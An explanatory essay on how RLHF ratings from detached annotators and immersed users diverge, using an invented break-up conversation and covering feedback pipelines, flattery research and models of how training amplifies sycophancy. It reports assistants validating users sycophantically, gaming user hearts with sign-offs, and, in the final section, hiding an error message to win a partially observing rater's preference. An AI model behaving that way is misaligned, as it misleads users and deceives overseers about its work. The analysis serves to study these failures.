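# Why detached raters and immersed users judge the same assistant reply differently

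## How human ratings of assistant replies are collected

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Their developers first train them on very large collections of text, then adjust them, partly using people's judgements of which replies are better. The best-known way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some of the judgements come from detached raters, who are lay annotators or experts who did not take part in the conversation. Others come from immersed users, the people the assistant was answering, who judge a reply during the conversation or just after it. The two groups can disagree about the same reply, and they have many opportunities to do so in long, personal conversations.

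A turn is one message from either side, and an exchange is a user's message and the reply to it. In an invented case, Hannah has been writing to an assistant about a break-up since early evening. She has described her former partner's silences after arguments, his habit of reading her phone and, around turn 13, a lie she told him. At turn 39 she writes that she thinks he knew exactly what he was doing. In its twentieth reply, at turn 40, the assistant says, "You're right, he was manipulating you."

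An annotator who sees only that exchange has a one-line accusation and a one-line agreement, and can't tell what the man did. The annotator may well rate the reply lower for sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or affirming a user more than the facts warrant. Another annotator might find it kind and rate it higher. A clinician would probably distinguish acknowledging that Hannah feels used, which is ordinary support, from agreeing that the man manipulated her, which endorses her account of events, or her moral verdict, about someone the assistant has never heard from. But a clinician with the full transcript could also see a pattern of control in the phone-reading and the silences, and think that somebody needed to name it.

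At one in the morning, Hannah feels believed for the first time in weeks and taps the thumbs-up. A month later, she may be glad of the reply because it helped her stop answering his calls. Or she may have sent him a message with the word "manipulating" in it, lost two shared friends over it, and now think the assistant had no business agreeing with her. A later judgement is what a user thinks of a reply after time has passed or after acting on it.

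Conversations like Hannah's do occur. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found some in which the assistant passed definitive judgement on absent people, labelling them "toxic," "narcissistic" or "abusive". Some users had sent messages that the assistant drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Even the most common severe kind of case, in which a conversation could leave the user with distorted beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships.

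### From a prompt to a reward model

RLHF usually uses preference pairs, each consisting of two replies to the same message and a label showing which one a rater preferred. Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the method uses comparisons because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Sometimes the rater also writes the prompt. In an early interface at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a data worker chatted with the model and chose between two possible answers. The worker took part in the conversation, but did so as a job and usually wasn't going through something like a break-up. Other datasets take their prompts from strangers' conversations. One is HelpSteer3-Preference, a public set of about 40,000 comparisons from the chipmaker NVIDIA, which documented the process unusually well.

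For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took prompts from two collections of real people's chats and had two different language models answer each one. Where a prompt came from the middle of a conversation, they replaced the chatbot's earlier messages with newly generated ones, because they wanted no ChatGPT text in the data. Annotators saw only the replacements, so a user's later messages may respond to something the annotators could not see. The researchers also capped the context, meaning everything before the final reply, at 2,000 words, and it averaged 3.5 turns. Hannah's conversation would not fit, because thirty-nine messages of little more than fifty words each would exceed the cap.

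Three to five annotators then compared only the two final replies. Each chose a point on a scale from −3 (the first reply is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie, and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. They could reject both replies as invalid. They could look up facts online but could not consult a language model.

Pooling the labels removes much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues dropped any item on which an annotator had rejected both replies, then kept the three scores closest to one another. If those three lay more than two points apart, they dropped the item; otherwise they rounded the average. Suppose five annotators compare "You're right, he was manipulating you" with a more guarded second reply, and give scores of +2, +2, +1, −2 and −3, where positive scores favor the guarded reply. This method keeps the three positive scores, rounds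 their average of 1.67 to 2, and records the guarded reply as better. It discards the scores of the two annotators who preferred the blunt reply, one of them strongly.

This filtering also inflates published figures for inter-rater reliability, the degree to which independent raters agree on the same items. Researchers measure it with statistics such as kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or the intraclass correlation (ICC), where 1 means perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89 and attribute it partly to removing outlying scores and contested items. They took large disagreement as a sign that a task was "overly subjective" or that annotators had missed something. A reply about a break-up seems likely to be removed on those grounds, so 0.89 is a poor guide to how much people agree about such replies.

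Instructions shape what annotators pay attention to. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes how a language model sorted the annotators' written justifications for NVIDIA's previous dataset by the factors they mentioned. About 90% mentioned factors close to the dataset's own criteria, such as helpfulness and correctness. Only 1.4% mentioned sycophantic factors, meaning resemblance to the prompt. The paper attributes this to the guidance to focus on substance. That may be right, but the count covers only what annotators wrote down, and they may not notice when they like a reply because it agrees with the user.

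The developer next trains a reward model, also called a preference model, on the pairs. The model is usually a language model altered to give each reply a single number, and training pushes the preferred reply's number above the other's. This step tends to discard how strongly raters preferred one reply. Lambert notes that some early projects collected preferences on an eight-point scale but reduced them to a binary label for training.

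From then on, the reward model rates replies in place of the annotators. In the training loop described in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the developer gives the assistant a prompt, has it write responses, rates them with the reward signals, and updates the assistant to make higher-rated responses more likely. If annotators tended to favour guarded replies to people in Hannah's position, the assistant will gradually become more guarded with them, including in conversations far longer than any annotator read.

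Every label in this process is a snapshot rating, which covers one reply and not what happened afterwards. According to Lambert, developers normally collect a preference only on the final prompt of a conversation. When they collect one at every reply, the conversation usually continues from the chosen answer, and it remains an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should also do the labeling.

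### Ratings from users

Users rate replies inside the product, most often with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some services also occasionally show a user two replies and ask which is better. Developers use these ratings in A/B tests to choose between versions of an assistant. They give each version to different users and compare the results. OpenAI runs such tests on a small number of users before a release and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

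Companies can also train models on user ratings. In April 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists data from user feedback among the possible training material for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, is the fullest published account of how this works. The team used the hearts that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot, which only about 0.1% of its messages receive. They assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to predict a heart from the reply, the latest prompt and up to ten turns of history. A reply without a heart counted as a negative example, so the data don't distinguish a user who agreed with the reply and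 moved on from one who disliked it. Hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and what the team calls "AI bonding", and people often used them to end a conversation warmly.

Han and colleagues then trained assistants on this heart predictor together with two reward models built from annotators' labels, one for helpfulness and one for safety. In a live A/B test, the version with the most weight on hearts drew 28% more of them than the version with none, but its scores from the helpfulness and safety models fell. This suggests that training heavily for what pleases users can produce replies that annotators would rate lower, although the scores came from models of annotators, not the annotators themselves. With too much weight on hearts, an assistant could also learn to repeat sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect them.

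Tapping a button also gives a snapshot rating. Hannah's thumbs-up draws on everything she remembers of the evening, but the log records only one tap on one reply, and nobody asks her to rate it again a month later.

### Written principles and AI-generated labels

Human ratings are now one of several influences on how assistants behave. Developers also write down how an assistant should behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour, and Anthropic has a comparable document called Claude's constitution.

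AI models help turn such documents into training data. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a language model reads two replies and picks the one that better fits a written principle. These choices are then used in training as human labels would be. In January 2026 Anthropic said that Claude uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including rankings of possible responses. Lambert also describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a model uses to grade each reply to a particular prompt. Much of the appeal of AI labels is their price. He says a human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and an AI label costs under a cent. As a rule of thumb, he considers human labels noisy but low in bias, and AI labels low in noise but biased.

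Developers still use human labels. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks of the company's crowd workers, and Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback still plays a central role after the initial training. Lambert regards the exact balance between human and AI labels in the latest models as unknown. An AI judge is in much the same position as a human annotator, because both are outside the conversation and see only the excerpt the developer supplies.

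### What the common datasets contain

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MUSIC*, observe that the widely used public preference datasets consist mostly of "single-turn" pairs, which are two replies to one prompt with no earlier conversation, or of longer conversations in which the two versions differ only in the final turn. They say this is because comparing two long conversations takes an annotator much more time and effort than comparing two replies.

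*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) lists the parts of the RLHFlow mixture, a popular bundle of about 796,000 samples.

| Dataset | Samples | Share | Content and labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | 43% | Instruction-following and truthfulness; labels by GPT-4 |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | 20% | Complex reasoning tasks |
| HH-RLHF (helpful part) | 115,396 | 14% | Conversations; labels by people |
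| SHP | 93,301 | 12% | Reddit discussions |
| HelpSteer | 37,131 | 5% | Helpfulness, coherence and similar criteria; labels by people |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 26,874 | 3% | Safety and helpfulness; labels by experts |
| Distilabel-Capybara | 14,811 | 2% | Multi-turn dialogue; labels by GPT-4 |
| Distilabel-Orca | 6,926 | 1% | Multi-turn dialogue; labels by GPT-4 |

GPT-4 labelled about 45% of these samples. The two sets the paper singles out as multi-turn make up less than 3% of the total. HH-RLHF also contains conversations, but Li and colleagues count it among the sets whose pairs often differ only at the end.

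That last feature matters when harm builds slowly. Suppose the assistant leaned a little further towards Hannah's account in each of its twenty replies. If an annotator compares two versions of the twentieth, the same nineteen replies precede both, so the label carries no information about whether those nineteen were good for her. Any harm to Hannah would be trajectory-level harm, which comes from how replies add up over a whole conversation, or a series of conversations, with one user. It need not be visible in any single reply. A reward model reads the context, so it might still penalise a reply that continues a bad pattern, but this would have to be tested.

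Some evidence suggests that the shortage of longer conversations affects assistants in more ordinary ways. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's answer late in a conversation with its answer to the same request asked in isolation. A score of 50% would mean the late answers were as good as the isolated ones. A 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, an open model, scored 35.0% after preference training on single-turn data, and 44.2% when 20,000 artificial multi-turn conversations were added. The requests were self-contained and GPT-4.1 judged the answers, so the result concerns general answer quality and doesn't test conversations like Hannah's.

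### Five differences between a detached rater and an immersed user

A study that only compares annotators' ratings with users' ratings changes several things at once, including personal stake. Hannah has to live with what she does about the reply, while the annotator moves on to the next item. This gives her a reason to care whether the advice is sound, but also a reason to want to hear that she was right.

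Hannah also knows the history behind the chat. She has read all forty turns and remembers years of the relationship that an annotator couldn't learn about even from the full transcript. But someone who has read hundreds of assistant replies may know how readily assistants write "you're right", which Hannah may not.

Her emotional state that night differs from the annotator's. Both her emotional state and the time of judgement can change while her stake stays the same. She rates the reply before anything has come of it, and so does the annotator, unless told how things turned out.

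The fifth difference is the unit rated, which may be one reply, an exchange, a whole conversation or months of conversations. The unit depends on the question asked as much as on who is rating. Hannah could approve of the reply at turn 40 and still say, if asked about the whole evening, that it left her worse off. An annotator could also rate the whole evening's conversation, given the time to read it.

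Researchers can vary some of these factors separately. If they show an annotator turns 1 to 38 but still ask only about turn 40, they change little besides the annotator's knowledge of the history. Asking Hannah again after a month changes the time of judgement and probably her emotional state. She also knows what happened next, but she still has much of her original stake.

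## What psychology found about participants and observers before chatbots

Decades before anyone rated a chatbot, psychologists were comparing the judgements of participants and onlookers. Research on flattery mainly concerns personal stake, and research on the "hot-cold empathy gap" concerns emotional state and the time of judgement. Studies of how people explain behaviour are relevant to stake and to knowledge of the history. Psychotherapy research is the closest parallel to rating assistants. Researchers collected ratings from clients, therapists and outside observers, who can differ in all five respects at once, and checked whose ratings correlated with recovery.

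### Flattery

Psychologists use the term "ingratiation" for tactics meant to win someone's liking, such as praising them or agreeing with their opinions. *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations* (Gordon, 1996) pooled earlier studies of how these tactics affect targets and onlookers. Ingratiation slightly improved evaluations of the ingratiator's performance and had a significantly stronger effect on how much people liked the ingratiator. The effects also varied with the tactic and how transparent it seemed. By analogy, Hannah could like the assistant more for agreeing with her without thinking much better of its advice, and a thumbs-up would not distinguish between the two judgments.

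The psychologist Roos Vonk compared recipients of flattery with onlookers in experiments published in 2002, and found that recipients judged the flatterer more favourably. One proposed reason is that recipients want to believe the good things they hear about themselves. A compliment to someone else doesn't raise an onlooker's self-esteem, so the onlooker is freer to question the flatterer's motives.

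Another proposed reason is that most people think fairly well of themselves, so praise that matches their self-image seems accurate. A man who already considers himself a good listener has no need to look for a motive when someone calls him one. Similarly, Hannah has already concluded that her former partner knew what he was doing, so "You're right" may seem to her like a correct statement rather than flattery.

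These explanations differ on who should be most susceptible to flattery. It should work best on people with a good self-image if it works by matching that image, but on those who feel bad about themselves if they use it to repair their self-esteem. Some evidence for repair comes from marketing research. The American Marketing Association's *Even Phony Flattery Helps Close Deals* summarises 2010 research by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta on flattery that recipients could tell was insincere. Recipients consciously lowered their opinion of the flatterer, but they also kept a more favourable implicit attitude, which had more influence.

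The trade magazine Medical Economics described what appears to be the same research. Fifty-five students read an overly flattering mailing from a shop and rated the shop higher, even though its motive was plain. They did so both when they had little time to think and when the researchers asked again a few days later. The effect was stronger in students who had criticised themselves and weaker in those who had practised self-affirmation.

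On this evidence, someone who writes to an assistant after a break-up may be unusually open to flattery, and knowing that assistants flatter may not fully protect them. But the group was small, and an advertisement matters far less to a student than a break-up does. The students also couldn't find out whether the compliment was true, whereas Hannah would learn something about the assistant's verdict if she sent her former partner a message based on it.

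### The hot-cold empathy gap

The economist George Loewenstein studied how badly people predict what they would want in a different emotional state, an error he called the hot-cold empathy gap. People in a calm, or "cold", state underestimate how much anger, fear or craving would change their preferences. People in a "hot" state underestimate how much the emotion or craving is influencing them, so they expect their current preferences to last. Both errors also affect judgements of other people.

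The reference entry *Hot-cold empathy gap* describes an experiment in which Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) tested the cold-to-hot direction with smokers. The smokers predicted how much they would value smoking during a second session. Some were craving a cigarette when they made the prediction (a hot state), and others were not (a cold state). Only the cold group underestimated how much they would value smoking.

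All of these people smoked, so they presumably knew what craving was like, yet they still underestimated it when they were calm. This suggests that giving annotators the whole transcript, or hiring annotators who have been through a bad break-up themselves, may not help much, because either would add knowledge without recreating the emotional state. Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) propose in *Changing Places* that people judge someone else's emotional reaction by first predicting how they would react themselves, then adjusting for differences between themselves and the other person. A calm annotator would get the first step wrong and then adjust from that mistaken prediction.

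This error could make a reply look worse or better than it was. An annotator working through a queue in the afternoon might underestimate how much being believed mattered to Hannah, and mark a warm reply as excessive. They might also underestimate how likely Hannah was to send an angry message at one in the morning, and miss the harm in a reply that encouraged her.

Hannah's own rating has the opposite weakness. At one in the morning she may take her feelings about the man as settled and assume she will still want to act on them the next day. When she judges the reply again a month later, she knows how things turned out, but she is calm again and may no longer appreciate how badly she needed the support.

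Experiments like the one with smokers test whether people can predict what someone will want, not whether getting it would be good for that person. A smoker craving a cigarette knows better than a calm observer how much he wants it, but he is no better able to decide whether he should have it.

### Explaining behaviour

In the early 1970s Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett argued that people tend to explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character, a pattern now called the actor-observer asymmetry. Someone who snaps at a friend, for example, blames a bad day, while the friend thinks that person has a temper. If ratings follow the same pattern, annotators would tend to attribute Hannah's distress to her personality, while she would attribute it to how the man treated her.

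Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis found little support for the classic form of the asymmetry, which textbooks had long presented as well established. After he corrected for possible publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more easily, the average effect was zero. For decades, researchers had cited a handful of supportive studies and overlooked many that found no asymmetry or the opposite one.

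The asymmetry did hold for negative events, and it reversed for positive ones. People were more likely to blame circumstances for their own bad conduct than for someone else's, and more likely to credit character for their own good conduct. In Hannah's conversation, this pattern applies to her and her former partner more than to her and the annotator. As an observer of his behaviour, she explains his lie by his character, while he might explain it by the pressure he was under. The assistant and anyone who reads the transcript have only her explanation.

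Malle's results therefore give some reason to expect one-sided accounts of a quarrel, but almost no reason to expect detached raters to generally judge users' characters harshly. But people do notice biases in others that they deny in themselves. If Hannah and an annotator learned that they had rated the same reply differently, each could easily blame the other's bias.

### Clients, therapists and outside observers

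Psychotherapy researchers began by asking clients and therapists about their relationship and later added outside raters. Raue, Castonguay and Goldfried (1993) note that observers have no direct access to the participants' thoughts and feelings, but they aren't personally involved and can rate recordings made long ago.

Clients, observers and therapists may not be measuring the same thing when they rate empathy. In *Empathy*, Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) distinguish between the empathy the client reports receiving, the empathy the observer sees expressed, and the therapist's own sense of being in tune with the client. Earlier research had found that ratings made from tapes correlated only moderately with clients' own ratings.

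Observers and clients also judged different amounts of material. For some of the earliest observer scales, trained raters listened to samples of two to five minutes from a session. They decided whether the therapist's response detracted from what the client had said, was interchangeable with it, or carried it forward. This is close to what an annotator does with a single assistant reply. Clients usually filled in a questionnaire about the therapist or the relationship, based on everything that had happened between them.

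Even two participants in the same conversation can judge it differently. *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* compared patients' ratings of their oncologists' empathy with the oncologists' ratings of themselves. Patients gave an average of 85 and oncologists 62, and the two ratings barely correlated (r = 0.12). Only the patients' ratings were associated with lower anxiety, greater satisfaction and better emotional well-being after the consultation. But patients also reported those outcomes themselves, so a patient who was content that day might have given favourable answers to everything.

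Meta-analyses of psychotherapy cover far more people. Elliott and colleagues combined 59 samples with 3,599 clients and found a correlation of 0.31 between therapists' empathy and the outcome of therapy, so empathy accounted for about 9% of the variation in outcomes. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) covered 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients and reported a correlation of 0.28 between outcome and the alliance, the quality of collaboration between client and therapist. Clients rate the alliance by responding to statements such as "My therapist and I respect each other." Both teams also broke the correlations down by who gave the ratings.

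| Who gave the rating | Empathy and outcome | Alliance and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Client | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Outside observer | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Therapist | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Other participants, such as partners and relatives | – | 0.25 |

Clients have the highest or joint-highest figure in both columns, but the differences are small. Elliott and colleagues found no significant difference between clients' ratings of empathy and those of observers or therapists. For the alliance, Flückiger and colleagues report only a trend towards lower correlations for observers than for clients (p = 0.078). Most studies used only one kind of rater, so the table largely compares different groups of studies, which varied a great deal for other reasons.

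*Therapist empathy and client outcome* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2018) updated the empathy analysis to cover 82 samples and 6,138 clients, and found an overall correlation of 0.28. According to the website Mad in America, clients' ratings again predicted outcome best. "Empathic accuracy" did clearly worse than the other measures in both analyses. Researchers scored it by asking therapists to guess how clients would describe themselves and comparing the guesses with the clients' answers. In the 2011 analysis, its correlation with outcome was only 0.08. Clients tended to improve when they felt understood, whether or not that feeling caused the improvement, but their improvement had little relation to how well therapists guessed their answers.

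Flückiger and colleagues tested whether alliance correlates with outcome only because clients who are getting better like their therapists more. In 66 studies that had adjusted for clients' condition at the start and for early improvement, the adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22, which was not a significant change. The correlation also did not differ significantly between outcomes judged by clients (0.25) and by independent observers (0.22). But some doubt about cause and effect remains, because nobody can ethically assign patients at random to a good or a bad alliance. The empathy results have a further weakness, which is that the correlation was slightly higher for global measures of outcome such as satisfaction. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that satisfaction begins to overlap with empathy itself.

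The same literature gives reasons to doubt ratings of isolated replies. Elliott et al. (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, studied how therapists reflect back what clients have expressed. Across 43 samples, the use of such reflections had virtually no relation to how effective the therapy was. The researchers concluded that timing, delivery and adjustment to the client are critical. Flückiger and colleagues make a similar point about the alliance, which builds over time and can't be found in any single response. From one exchange, an annotator can easily see that the reply at turn 40 contains a validating phrase, but it is harder to tell whether the phrase came at the right moment for Hannah.

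### What to expect when users and outsiders disagree

Research on flattery and research on the empathy gap both predict that Hannah will rate "You're right, he was manipulating you" higher than an annotator does, but they differ on who is mistaken. The flattery explanation is that Hannah's wish to hear the reply inflates her rating, while the empathy-gap explanation is that the annotator's calm lowers the annotator's rating. A study that finds only that users rate such replies higher doesn't show which explanation applies, and both could apply to the same reply.

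Varying the reply would help identify the cause. Suppose the assistant had comforted Hannah by acknowledging how used she felt, without agreeing with her about the man. If calm annotators undervalue comfort, users should still rate this reply higher than annotators do, as they would the original. If the cause is mainly Hannah's wish to hear that she was right, the two groups' ratings should be much closer for this reply than for the original.

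In psychotherapy, clients' ratings predict recovery at least as well as observers' ratings do. They should predict it worse if a wish for approval outweighed everything else in them, so this result counts against the most pessimistic reading of the flattery research. It is the best precedent for taking users' ratings of assistants seriously, but it may not fully apply, because clients were mostly judging a relationship and a thumbs-up concerns one reply. Therapists also don't have their manner adjusted, over millions of conversations, towards whatever earns the highest rating. A rating that goes with good outcomes in ordinary therapy could stop doing so once a developer trains an assistant to raise it, much as Meta's assistants scored lower for helpfulness after training to earn hearts.

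The evidence also conflicts on whether Hannah's view of the reply would change with time. The empathy gap implies that it could change as soon as she calms down, before she has acted on the reply or learned anything new. But the students who read the flattering advertisement still favoured the shop days later. Asking Hannah the next morning, before she had sent any message, would help separate the effect of calming down from the effect of knowing how things turned out.

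## What a reward model learns from single-reply ratings

Whichever of Hannah and the annotator judges the reply better, a reward model receives only labels. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula published in 1952 that turns the results of paired comparisons into scores. For two replies A and B in the same context x,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)).

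Here r is the reward model's score for a reply, and σ converts a difference between two scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's score rises further above B's. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. The context x is whatever the developer shows the rater before the two replies. For Hannah, it could be her last message alone or all 39 turns.

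The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so comparing two versions of the twentieth reply gives no information about the first nineteen. If the reward model took ten points off both versions because the conversation had already left Hannah worse off, the predicted probability would stay the same.

### How a small preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose 55% of raters prefer the validating reply, "You're right, he was manipulating you", to a guarded one that acknowledges Hannah's feelings without judging the man. The two replies' scores then differ by ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

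The developer next trains the assistant to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, write the goal as the average score minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's probabilities have moved. In the ideal solution, each reply's new probability is proportional to its old one times e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score. With β = 0.1, the validating reply's 0.20 higher score multiplies its odds by e^(0.20/0.1) ≈ 7.4. An assistant that used to validate half the time now does so about 88% of the time.

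The reward model in this example represents the raters perfectly, so better measurement wouldn't help. Xiao and colleagues show that this kind of distortion can persist even with a perfect reward model. With no penalty, a 51% majority makes the assistant give the majority's reply every time. A heavier penalty weakens the effect, and at β = 1 Hannah's assistant would validate 55% of the time, just as the raters would. The starting point also matters. An assistant that originally validated 2% of the time would reach only 13% at β = 0.1.

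Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove when this kind of amplification occurs with any number of possible replies. Their first theorem applies to any behaviour that can be measured in a reply. Training makes the behaviour more common exactly when, among the original model's replies, it is positively correlated with e^(r/β). If each reply either endorses the user's view or doesn't, the change in the rate of endorsement is

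p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

p is the original rate, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among endorsing replies, m₀ is the average among other replies, and Z is the average among all replies. For Hannah's assistant, p is 0.5, m₁ is 7.4, m₀ is 1 and Z is 4.2. The formula gives a rise of 38 percentage points, from 50% to 88%, as before.

The second theorem covers light training, meaning a heavy penalty. In that case, endorsement becomes more common if endorsing replies have a higher ordinary average score than the others. Two more theorems relate this gap in average scores to the raters' preferences. Both use the log-odds that raters prefer the endorsing reply, averaged over every pairing of an endorsing reply with a non-endorsing one. If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap is positive exactly when this average is positive. If the fit is imperfect, the gap is guaranteed to be positive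 only when the average exceeds a margin that grows with the error.

Raters can therefore choose endorsement in most comparisons without creating the gap. Suppose 95% of the endorsing replies beat guarded ones 60% of the time, and the other 5% are so fawning that they lose 9,999 times in 10,000. Endorsement wins 57% of comparisons overall, but its average score is lower because the fawning replies score so far below the guarded ones. Very light training would make endorsement slightly rarer. Heavier training would make it more common, because the assistant would drop the fawning replies and keep the more moderate ones. Conversely, a few corrections with exceptionally high scores can make heavy training favour correction even though light training favours endorsement.

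The proofs assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation, which no developer has. Shapira and colleagues also define sycophancy as endorsing a false belief, and nobody reading Hannah's conversation knows whether hers is false. But the first theorem doesn't depend on whether the belief is false, so it would apply equally if the man had manipulated her. In practice, the researchers found a tilt towards agreement on roughly 30–40% of the factual questions they tested with public reward models.

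Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that assistants trained on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than those trained on independent raters' labels. Their reasoning is that people may prefer a reply because it matches their own belief, and someone who wrote the prompt is especially likely to share the belief expressed in it. If they are right, that is a reason against relying on Hannah's thumbs-up for endorsement, though it has little bearing on her judgement of comfort.

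### Small steps in a long conversation

Amplification makes validation more frequent, but harm can build up even without amplification. In a hypothetical example, Hannah's conviction that her former partner set out to hurt her is scored from 0 to 100. It starts at 20, each validating reply adds 2 points, and guarded replies leave it unchanged. Above 70, she will do something she later regrets, such as sending an accusation to all their shared friends. The 26th validating reply raises the score to 72. Twenty such replies by turn 40 would raise it only to 60, so she could stop for the night before any harm was done, then pass 70 after six more the next evening.

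At each step, including the 26th reply, raters compare the same kinds of reply and 55% choose the validating one. An assistant that validates half the time needs 52 replies on average to take her past 70, and one that validates 88% of the time needs 29. Xiao and colleagues propose a different penalty that would make an assistant match the raters' proportions. That assistant would validate 55% of the time and need about 47 replies, so removing the amplification would delay the harm but not prevent it.

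The steady two-point rise is invented, but in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled how such a rise could happen. They simulated a user who starts out 50% confident that a claim is true. In each round, she states an opinion, drawn at random according to her current belief, and the chatbot reports one piece of evidence. Genuine evidence points towards the truth three times in five. When the chatbot is sycophantic, it instead reports whatever most supports the opinion she has just stated, inventing it if necessary.

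The user applies the rules of probability perfectly but assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each report multiplies or divides her odds by 1.5, so she passes 99% confidence in the false view once the reports for it outnumber those against it by twelve. The researchers assume she might act dangerously at that point. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Users almost never reached 99% confidence with an impartial chatbot, but half did with a fully sycophantic one. Significantly more users reached it than with the impartial chatbot even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

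Chandra and colleagues then limited the chatbot to true evidence. This reduced the problem but did not remove it, because the chatbot could still choose which truths to mention. An annotator who checked those replies one at a time would have found no false statements. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped only partly, as did combining both measures. The results show that a spiral doesn't require errors of reasoning, but they don't measure how often real people spiral, since the users were simulated and the researchers chose the settings arbitrarily.

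*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains why agreement misleads even a careful reasoner. The user treats each reply as independent evidence, although the chatbot chose it to fit what the user already believed. Hannah may feel that the assistant has confirmed her account twenty times, but all twenty replies were based on that account.

### Information the reward model never receives

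The 55% figure could conceal a disagreement between users and annotators. If 70% of users but only 40% of annotators prefer the validating reply, pooling equal numbers of labels from each group gives 55%.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this problem hidden context, meaning information that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model doesn't receive. It could be who the rater is, their mood, or the instructions they followed. In Hannah's case, it includes the hour, her distress and everything she knows about the man but never typed.

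The researchers prove that a standard reward model combines hidden contexts by a voting rule called the Borda count, which ranks replies by the average share of comparisons each would win against the alternatives. The ranking reflects how many people prefer a reply but largely ignores how much it matters to them. In their example, an assistant advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and mildly prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training then makes the assistant mention the grants less, which greatly harms the minority who need them.

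The same could happen to people who write what Hannah wrote. Suppose 55 out of 100 gain one unit of well-being from the validating reply, while 45 lose five units because they act on it. If each person could foresee their own outcome and chose accordingly, 55% would still pick validation. The reward model would therefore score it higher, even though it lowers average well-being by 1.7 units.

Collecting more comparisons won't necessarily help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone when some context is hidden. The ranking still comes out right if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply. But validation probably has more variable consequences than a guarded reply, since it helps some users a great deal and seriously harms others. The researchers also warn against simply giving more weight to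 strong preferences, because this could give too much influence to whoever has the most extreme ones.

Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each reply, with a wide range indicating disagreement among raters. For the validating reply, this could prompt the developer to look at who disagreed and why. It would not reveal harm that none of the raters knew about, because that harm would not have affected their labels.

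### Missing the past and missing the future

A rater may not know what came before a reply or what happens after it, and discussions of context often confuse the two. An annotator who sees only turns 39 and 40 doesn't know what came before, though a longer transcript can supply much of it. Nobody who rates the reply that night, not even Hannah, knows what will happen afterward, and no transcript ending at turn 40 can include it.

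*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses raters who see only part of what happened. These raters fill the gaps with assumptions, and RLHF then favours whatever looks best under those assumptions. In the paper's example, an assistant fails to install some software and hides the error message. The rater sees a clean log, assumes all went well, and prefers that log to an honest one of the same failure.

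An annotator who hasn't seen Hannah's first 38 turns could make a similar mistake. If the reply began, "From everything you've told me, he was manipulating you," the annotator might assume she had described a good deal of evidence. Training on such labels could teach the assistant to sound well informed whether or not it was. Showing the annotator the full conversation would reveal that the claim was unsupported, but would still leave out anything Hannah hadn't typed. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew exactly how the assistant behaves wouldn't make this error. No real annotator meets that standard, but an experienced one is a little closer to it than most users are.

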